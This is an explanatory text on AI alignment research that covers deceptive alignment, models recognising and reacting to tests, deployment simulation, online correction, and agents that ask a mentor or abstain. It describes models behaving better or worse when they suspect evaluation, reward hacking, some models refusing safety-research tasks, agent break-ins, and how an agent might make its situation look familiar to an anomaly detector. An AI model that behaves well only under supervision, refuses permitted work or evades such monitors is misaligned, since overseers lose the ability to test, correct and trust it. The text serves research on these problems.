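Some tasks are too high-stakes to test realistically. Developers can simulate a city's housing authority, but no real tenant will lose a home if the model mismanages the simulation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model that understands its circumstances well could therefore reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however well the researchers had built the simulation.

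Tests also differ from deployment in that somebody records and judges the system's behaviour in every test, while nobody reads most of what it does once deployed. Developers cannot add unsupervised cases to a test suite, because observing a case makes it supervised.

Hubinger's random checks narrow this gap, since somebody might examine any given real case. How much they help depends on how many harmful actions a system needs to take. Suppose a developer inspects a random 1% of a system's actions before they take effect. If 300 of the actions are harmful, the developer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a single action does all the harm, the chance is 1%. This low chance matters much less when each failure is small and reversible, a setting known as low-stakes alignment.

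### Good behaviour that depends on supervision

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well because it expects people to be checking, but has its own goal that it would pursue if they weren't. Hubinger's account of it builds on mesa-optimization, the term he used in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) for cases where training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Optimisation then also happens one level below where developers expect it.

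The argument that such a system would pass its tests has four steps:

1. Training has given the system a goal that differs from the intended one.
2. The system understands that people will retrain it, or decline to release it, if they see it pursue that goal.
3. It cares about outcomes beyond the test, so it does better by its own goal if it behaves as intended for now.
4. It can tell reasonably well when nobody is supervising it.

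Ebtekar and colleagues would call such a system "saferous", with supervision as the condition E. Their simplicity argument is weaker here than against an arbitrary exception, because a system with a long-term goal and a good understanding of its situation could work out the exception for itself. Nothing extra would have to be built into the goal.

Deceptive alignment also differs from the failure in CoinRun. The CoinRun agents had no notion of being in a test, so moving the coin to new places was enough to reveal what they had learned. More varied tests help much less with a system that behaves differently when supervised, because every new test is also supervised.

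Yudkowsky illustrates this with a stranger who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday is no use as a test, because a con man would hand them over just as an honest person would. The philosopher John Danaher worried that this reasoning seems to imply that no amount of evidence could ever rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky replied that it applies only to outward behaviour over a short period, and that evidence could come from elsewhere, such as from monitoring the system's reasoning.

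Bayes' rule shows how much the tests are worth. Compare a system that always behaves well with one that does so only when it expects supervision, and suppose the latter misjudges its situation and misbehaves in a share f of tests. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the well-behaved system are

prior odds × 1/(1 − f)ⁿ.

With n = 3,000, the tests multiply the odds by about 20 if f = 0.1%, which is substantial evidence, but by only 1.03 if f = 0.001%, which is almost none. Yudkowsky's con man corresponds to f = 0. How much a clean record shows therefore depends on how reliably the system recognises tests and how confident it has to be before it misbehaves. The formula does not give the prior odds, which depend on how often training produces such systems.

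### Systems that cannot tell a test from use

A system that cannot distinguish tests from real use cannot behave differently in them, whatever its goals are. This argument is sound, and the earlier bound on total variation distance makes it exact. Let T be the distribution of test cases and D that of deployment cases, including every cue the system can observe. If the system misbehaves in a share r_T of tests and a share r_D of real cases, then

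r_D ≤ r_T + TV(T, D).

If the test and deployment distributions are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero, and 3,000 independent tests without a failure limit the failure rate in deployment to 0.1%. This holds even for a system that is willing to deceive its developers.

The limit is still only an average-case guarantee. A system that misbehaved at random once in 10,000 cases would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, even if it couldn't recognise them as tests. The argument also depends on the system being unable to tell tests from deployment, so researchers have begun to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

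### How often models mention being tested

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the simplest measure of test awareness is how often they mention a test unprompted. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, first saw this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

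Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, found that that rise happened while the model was being trained to become more capable, before any safety training. This training included no alignment tests. The model never mentioned an alignment test during capability tests at any stage, so it had not simply become more suspicious of everything. But it did reason more about how tasks were scored or monitored, a broader habit that grew on both alignment and capability tests.

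The model's habit of reasoning about oversight did not reliably improve its behaviour, since the overall rate of misaligned actions changed little during the run. In one test, later training greatly reduced both the misaligned actions and the reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model's motives had changed or it had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

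Other experiments do indicate that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In one that Hobbhahn describes, researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted them. Anthropic altered internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and some of these changes made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Hobbhahn cautions that the Anthropic result leaves open questions about cause and effect. The effects were also partial. He thinks this may be because several motives drive a model's behaviour at once, or because editing the visible text leaves other signs of awareness in place.

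A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in deployment, because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. That belief is dangerous if it is false, and some of the break-ins of July 2026 happened during evaluations.

### How well models recognise tests when asked

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real chats and coding sessions, and asked every model up to five questions about each one. Each transcript's score was its share of "test" answers.

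The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

If the total variation distance between two distributions is TV, nobody can achieve an AUROC above

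1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

An AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies that TV is at least 0.53 for these transcripts. With TV that large, the bound on r_D would allow a system with a perfect record on the tests to misbehave in more than half of real cases. The bound only shows which rates of misbehaviour the tests fail to rule out, and doesn't predict how often the system will misbehave.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may never consider the question unprompted, so the researchers regard their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public sources and probably differ from any company's traffic.

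The measurements are also easy to bias. Every judge model rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. Small differences between published figures therefore mean little, but scores well above chance across all 12 models are hard to attribute to bias alone.

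*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

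### Making tests resemble use

The most direct way to make tests resemble deployment is to build them from real usage data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared the forecasts from these grades with the new model's behaviour in about the same kind of traffic. The study used roughly 1.3 million conversations in total.

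Across three releases, the forecasts closely matched the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the forecasts had the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they do in real traffic. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, the forecast for one kind of reward hacking was 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

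Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfect. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what people will ask.

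The rule of three applies to this method as well. The researchers set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that rare, they would need about 100,000 replies and a grader that never missed one. In ten million replies, the same behaviour would occur about 300 times. Past conversations also cannot represent uses that do not exist yet, and the main experiments excluded business customers and coding agents.

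For agents in high-stakes roles, there may be no past conversations to use. Souly and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, modelled closely on a real product. To separate the realism of the environment from that of the task, they first ran ordinary tasks from their colleagues' work through the simulation. When asked which of two transcripts was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. This figure may overstate the best model's ability, because a different model had written the real transcripts and the difference in style could have given them away.

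Souly and colleagues then gave the models tasks in AI safety research that offered opportunities for sabotage. Every model they asked to compare transcripts rated these tasks as more test-like than real work, although the environment was the same. Without any prompting, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. A better simulation cannot remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues note that this suspicion would not be a problem if models received the same tasks in deployment and were equally suspicious there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that models rarely reasoned about oversight in real traffic.

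Souly and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested sabotaged safety research, though two often refused the work. They treat this as initial evidence that the preview version of Opus 4.5 is not inclined to such sabotage. They acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

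## Alignment methods that do not rely on deployment resembling training

Developers who cannot make their tests resemble deployment need methods that still work when the two differ. The No Free Lunch counting argument shows that no method can work without assumptions, but developers can replace the IID assumption with another, such as that similar situations call for similar actions or that someone is available to help.

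### Training on the most dangerous decisions

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd suggests including dangerous situations in training by generating many scenarios around a few high-stakes decisions. In one scenario, a user argues persuasively that leaving a model's weights under its developer's sole control risks a disaster, and asks the model to help copy them elsewhere. In another, the model realises that it could influence people into running the world in a way that almost everyone would prefer. The feedback would come from a method like Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

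Herd would also vary details that should make no difference, such as the setting and the length of the prompt. He cites a 2016 experiment that trained a flying robot in simulated rooms. Varying the simulated wall colours, lighting and furniture greatly helped the robot fly in real rooms.

This approach assumes that the wider training set comes close enough to every decision that matters. In the earlier bound, L_Q ≤ M · L_P + q, widening the training set moves situations out of q, the share that training left out, and into the first term. This helps, but M may be large. If high-stakes decisions make up 0.1% of training and 10% of some later use, M is 100, and the developer needs a training error below 0.01% to guarantee an error below 1%. An adversary like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in mazes could help find the scenarios that most need attention.

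Herd has not tested the proposal. The closest supporting evidence is Kutasov and colleagues' finding that a small set of ethical advice changed how Claude acted when it faced dilemmas itself. But a commenter on Herd's post pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have tried much the same thing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being evaluated. Herd agreed that the attempt had largely backfired. He suspects the model learned to recognise the examples as tests because they were too few and too similar, and he would try more varied ones. Another commenter doubted this is feasible, because text varies in so many ways that covering even a slightly wider range would spread the examples much more thinly.

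Herd's main worry is that such training could amount to lying to the model. He imagines developers training a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason very well, then, as a last step, training it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects a strong reasoner to notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but developers train models for several aims at once, including following instructions and keeping users engaged.

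Herd thinks the training could still work as a legitimate tie-breaker if the model finds no strong arguments for other goals. It is hard to say when this would apply, because nobody knows what the "true goal" of a system as untidy as a language model would be. Conflicting training can do damage even if the model does no such reasoning. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, 164 contrary examples were enough to make models abandon the charter they had learned. Herd suspects that a single simple aim, such as following instructions from particular people, would be easier to train consistently than a balance of several values.

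### Correcting a system while people use it

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers a case in which developers don't have to foresee the difficult situations. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developers can then keep training the system on the cases it meets. When the cases change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the errors add up to much.

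Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let y\*_t be the aligned system's output. The total utility lost over T steps is then the sum of the losses at each step:

Σ [U_t(y\*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

An action's effects on later situations are already included in its own U_t, so they need no separate treatment. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single output can make to U_t. It plays the same part as u in Ross and colleagues' bound for imitators. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a case. Christiano's target is a total loss of at most about

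ρ · k · √T.

The loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which approaches zero as the system stays in use.

A standard proof from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act, shows why this doesn't require the IID assumption. Take k = 1. Let θ_t be the model's parameters at step t and θ\* the best fixed parameters. After each case, the developer moves the parameters a small step η against the gradient g_t of that case's loss ℓ_t. If the loss is convex, the excess loss on that case is at most

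(|θ_t − θ\*|² − |θ_{t+1} − θ\*|²) / (2η) + η|g_t|²/2.

The first part measures how much closer to θ\* the step brought the model. When the first parts are added up over all T steps, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving at most D²/(2η), where D is the initial distance to θ\*. If no gradient is longer than G, the second parts add up to at most ηG²T/2. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes the total at most D · G · √T. The inequality holds for each case separately, so the cases may come from a changing distribution or depend on the system's earlier outputs.

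For example, suppose no decision can do more than £10 of damage, and the system makes 100 more decisions before it has learned from a mistake. Taking the constant factor as one, the bound after a million decisions is £10 · 100 · 1,000 = £1 million, or £1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is 10p per decision. If a single decision could do £1 billion of damage, the bound after 100 million decisions would still be £10 million per decision. The average might eventually look good, but retraining could not undo the damage already done.

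The low-stakes condition also requires that no AI system can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. The break-ins of July 2026 are a warning, since the agents had entered other organisations' systems before anyone retrained them.

The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. Christiano concedes this but expects a similar result to hold in practice. He argues that failing to find the best network in training hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, and that any satisfactory alignment method has to show that an aligned network is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

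A more serious difficulty is that the method needs correct judgements of the new cases. Nobody can compute U_t exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. People could still lose control of that world if they did not understand the pieces. The method could also fail if a system slowly changed what its users approve of, since retraining on their latest judgements would reinforce the change. Christiano treats the low-stakes case as one half of alignment and handling catastrophes as the other.

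### Whether an agent notices that something has changed

If a mistake would be irreversible, a system has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar before it acts. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes training agents to do this and then ask a person for help. This replaces the assumption that deployment resembles training with the assumption that the agent can tell when it doesn't.

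In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let it ask the expert for its next move.

The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure, for instance when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. This helped even when the agent asked rarely, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary observations look like and gives unusual ones a high score. The detector, applied to the agent's internal features, did better than the methods based on uncertainty. However, an agent that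 asked at random with a fixed probability at every step clearly beat the uncertainty methods and did about as well as the detector.

Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules directly on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do, to find out how much better such a rule could be. Both far outperformed every other method. The rule given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features asked less often when a coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

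Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on their agents' critic. An agent that never learned to represent the coin can't detect that it has moved. The same could happen with values. If two kinds of request never needed different answers in training, a network may not distinguish them, and a detector that relies on the network's features won't flag anything unusual when the difference starts to matter.

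In an unpublished follow-up that Plaut describes, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked at random at each step. More sophisticated methods, including an anomaly detector and an ensemble of networks, did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand over to the expert.

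Asking at random at each step works as a loose time limit. With a probability q per step, the chance of having asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

For q = 0.5%, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is 39% after 100 steps and 92% after 500. An agent that finishes quickly will therefore probably not ask, while one stuck at the wall probably will. Plaut notes that this only works because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal killed the character, help would often come too late. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

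Language models may have better information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The chat models' probabilities were poor estimates of how often their answers were right, but correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. For example, a model that always gave its correct answers 90% and its wrong ones 80% would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate the two perfectly. The probabilities of more capable models separated correct answers from wrong ones better. However, these questions had objectively correct answers. A model that has learned a proxy goal may be confident about what to do, as the CoinRun agent apparently was when it passed the coin.

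### A guarantee for agents that can ask a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what an agent could achieve if it recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent never observes this probability. Its objective is the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Because small risks compound over many rounds, this product can be low even when the average payoff is high.

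In place of IID inputs, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

An action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input, and L limits how quickly its safety can decline as the inputs become less similar.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of questions falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the inputs are IID. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin toss decides which is which. With L = 1, the risk can be 0.005% in the middle of a section and averages 0.0025%. An agent that asks 1,000 questions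 in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

(1 − 0.000025)^450,000 ≈ e^(−11.25),

or about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would have avoided it with certainty. Nothing about the inputs changed over time, so a guarantee against catastrophe can require more than the IID assumption.

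The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family of fairly simple policies, such as those that approve every repair below some fixed cost. The agent then only has to find the cut-off, whereas it would have to learn the 10,000 coin tosses one by one. For some families, the inputs can come in any order and even depend on the agent's earlier actions. For others, including cut-offs, the distribution may change every round, but no region may be more than a fixed number of times as probable as under a uniform distribution. This limit resembles the factor M in the bound for covariate shift.

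The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy in the family (or an approximation of it), asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits the number of mistakes. The second part takes the action that the chosen policy recommends only if the mentor has already shown that action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor. If every such input is within distance r, local generalization limits the loss from any single mistake to L · r.

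For n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's overall chance of safety falls short of the mentor's by at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which it asks for help is at most about T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both bounds approach zero as T grows, so the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help.

How long this takes depends heavily on n. In one dimension, the bound on the share of questions is 10% after a million rounds. In ten dimensions it is 72%, and still 52% after a trillion rounds. A network's description of a text may have thousands of dimensions, so these bounds are almost uninformative for a language model. A later version of the algorithm covers cases where an agent's actions can irreversibly change its future situations. In his research agenda, Plaut says this version is not meant for practical use. He regards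 it as support for the general strategy of following an ordinary learning algorithm and asking for help when out of distribution.

Local generalization may also fail for values. A tenant's request that an assistant send her new address to her sister is worded almost identically to a request to send it to a violent former partner. Plaut argues that two situations that call for different actions are not really similar, and that a better description would represent them as less similar. The agent need not know that description, as long as it can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. He acknowledges that it is unclear whether existing detectors measure similarity in the right way, and the CoinRun results are not encouraging.

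The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor would approve an answer that cites an invented law, the agent learns to give that answer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Declining to act when nobody can help

Without a mentor, the agent faces what Plaut calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell them apart in advance, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Liaw and Plaut (2025) avoid this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn* by assuming that the agent always has a safe option.

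In each round, their agent sees an input and either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains. Abstaining earns exactly zero and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the loss has no limit. The input's distance from a fixed point that represents the training distribution measures how unfamiliar it is. Acting at that point earns a positive reward r₀, and the reward can't change faster than L per unit of distance. At distance d it is therefore at least

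r₀ − L · d.

With r₀ = 0.5 and L = 1, an agent acting at a distance of 0.3 earns at least 0.2. At a distance of 2 it could lose up to 1.5, and at 100 it could lose up to 99.5.

The algorithm divides the inputs into small regions. In regions near the training distribution, the agent acts until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. Far from the training distribution, it always abstains, even though acting might sometimes have helped. The boundary is farther out when the agent will run for longer, because larger mistakes matter less over a longer run. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round approaches zero.

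The paper also shows that without such caution, if extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. But caution doesn't help if every input is far away. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L = 1. Acting earns either 1 every time or −999 every time, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. If it acts even once, it has a 50% chance of losing 999. If it never acts, it has a 50% chance of missing a total reward of 1,000. The expected regret is about 500 either way, or half a point per round, and the regret per round stays at about that level if the number of rounds and the distance grow together.

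The algorithm still relies partly on the IID assumption. Deployment may differ from training in any way, but the inputs in deployment must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee therefore covers a single change at launch, but not a world that keeps changing or one that the agent's own actions change. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

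In many jobs, doing nothing is unsafe. An assistant that manages repairs can't ignore a report of a gas leak just because the wording is unfamiliar. Plaut allows for this by defining abstention more broadly, as following any fallback policy known to be safe. The developer then needs a fallback, such as calling an emergency engineer, that is safe in situations nobody foresaw. Finding one may be nearly as hard as the original problem.

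### Telling language-model agents that they may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simple form of abstention with language models. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools and added a paragraph to the usual instructions. One version told the agent only that it could quit at any time. A longer version required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

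According to Plaut, one of the researchers, the longer version raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The shorter version raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The commercial models (Gemini, Claude and GPT) gained 0.64 in safety on average, though some lost more helpfulness. These models could evidently recognise many risky situations without further training but tended to proceed anyway.

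The experiment does not show whether the option to quit caused the effect, because any instruction to be careful might have had a similar one. Plaut says the team plans to test a cautionary instruction that doesn't mention quitting. The results are also averages from a single set of tasks, so they give little information about rare disasters. Quitting can also do harm if the agent is halfway through a job. For example, an agent that gives notice on a tenant's flat and quits before securing the next one leaves her worse off than if it had never started.

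### Acting only where several value functions agree

A developer could also keep several value functions that fit the training data and have the system act only where they agree. For the coffee robot, suppose there are three such functions, and breaking a vase subtracts c cups of coffee from the outcome's value, where c is 100, 0 or −100 depending on the function. Getting the coffee by reaching around the vase takes a little longer, so it is worth 0.99 cups instead of 1.

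| Action | c = 100 | c = 0 | c = −100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach around the vase | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Knock the vase over | −99 | 1 | 101 | 1 | −99 |

A robot that maximises the average value across the candidates would break the vase. A pessimistic robot, which chooses the action with the best worst case, would reach around it. A robot that acts only when all the candidates rank the same action highest would stop and ask, because they differ on which action is better.

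Pessimism comes with a simple guarantee if the true value function V\* is among the candidates. Measure every candidate relative to doing nothing, so that doing nothing is worth zero under all of them. The best worst case is then at least zero, because doing nothing is always available. For the chosen action a,

V\*(a) ≥ min V_i(a) ≥ 0,

where the minimum is over all the candidates V_i. The action is therefore no worse than doing nothing, however unfamiliar the situation.

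There is also a guarantee for a system that asks people whenever the candidates disagree. If one of the N candidates is V\* and people always answer correctly, each answer eliminates at least one wrong candidate, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions. Whenever the remaining candidates agree, they agree with V\*. This holds for any sequence of situations, so the developer can assume that V\* is among the candidates instead of making the IID assumption.

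Choosing a set of candidates that satisfies this assumption and is still useful is hard. In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, where each of 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, a set of all the rules that fit would contain 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion), and they would disagree about every unseen input. The system would have to ask about each one, and a pessimistic system would hardly ever do anything. A small set avoids this but may not contain the right rule. Many earlier systems that ask for help take a Bayesian approach, weighting candidate models of the world by their probability given the evidence. Plaut and colleagues note that such systems need a set that contains the true model, or something close to it, and an environment simple enough for the calculation. They chose local generalization partly to avoid these requirements, though they don't rule out returning to the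 Bayesian approach.

In practice, developers might train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks each had an independent 50% chance of approving a harmful action, all five would approve it only about 3% of the time. But the networks share data and inductive bias, so they may well make the same mistake. Five CoinRun agents that had all learned to run right would still agree with each other as they ran past the coin. This may be why the ensemble in the CoinRun follow-up did no better than asking at random. Deliberately searching for networks that fit the training data but disagree elsewhere would be more informative, provided that one of them represented the coin.

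### Whether a misaligned agent would ask

Plaut argues that none of the usual alternatives to asking for help can solve the problem alone. Wider training cannot cover situations that don't exist yet. Better generalisation cannot settle a question that the training data leave open, such as what a vase is worth. Constant human supervision would take too many people, and they might react too slowly. A supervising AI could also misgeneralise.

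These objections hold against anyone who claims a complete solution, and Plaut does not deny that the alternatives help. They also apply in part to his own approach, because an agent has to learn when to ask, and what it learns can fail to carry over to deployment, as happened in CoinRun. An unnecessary question does little harm, since it only takes up somebody's time, but that time adds up. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions an hour and ask about 1% of them, people have to answer 1,000 questions an hour. Plaut thinks nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to do so anyway.

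Another objection is that a misaligned agent would not want to ask for help. Plaut agrees that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but he replies that asking for help is meant to be used in training, not to catch misaligned agents after release. During training, developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

The reply is correct about an agent that is uncertain. Suppose an agent's objective is whatever its tenant wants, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants to give notice. Sending the notice is worth 1 if she wants to leave and −1 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Not sending it is worth 0. Asking first reduces the value by 0.1, but the agent then sends the notice only if she wants it to. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the agent asks. An agent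 that is certain she wants to leave expects 1 from sending the notice and 0.9 from asking first, so it doesn't ask, even if it is wrong. An agent that is indifferent to what she wants doesn't ask either.

The reply therefore depends on training to produce the right kind of uncertainty. Behaviour in training cannot fully confirm that it has, because an agent that asks whenever it is unsure would behave the same way as one that asks only when it expects supervision.

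Developers can reduce their dependence on the agent's motives by not letting the agent decide when to ask for help. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, a fixed rule decides from distances whether to call the mentor, whatever action the learned policy recommends. The anomaly detector in CoinRun was also separate from the agent's policy. To avoid asking, an agent would have to make its situation look familiar to the detector. This is well beyond a CoinRun agent, but a more capable system might manage it, particularly if the detector's inputs include the system's own notes or internal features. A detector that uses only inputs the agent can't influence would be harder to deceive, but it would miss any danger that comes from the agent's plans rather than its surroundings.
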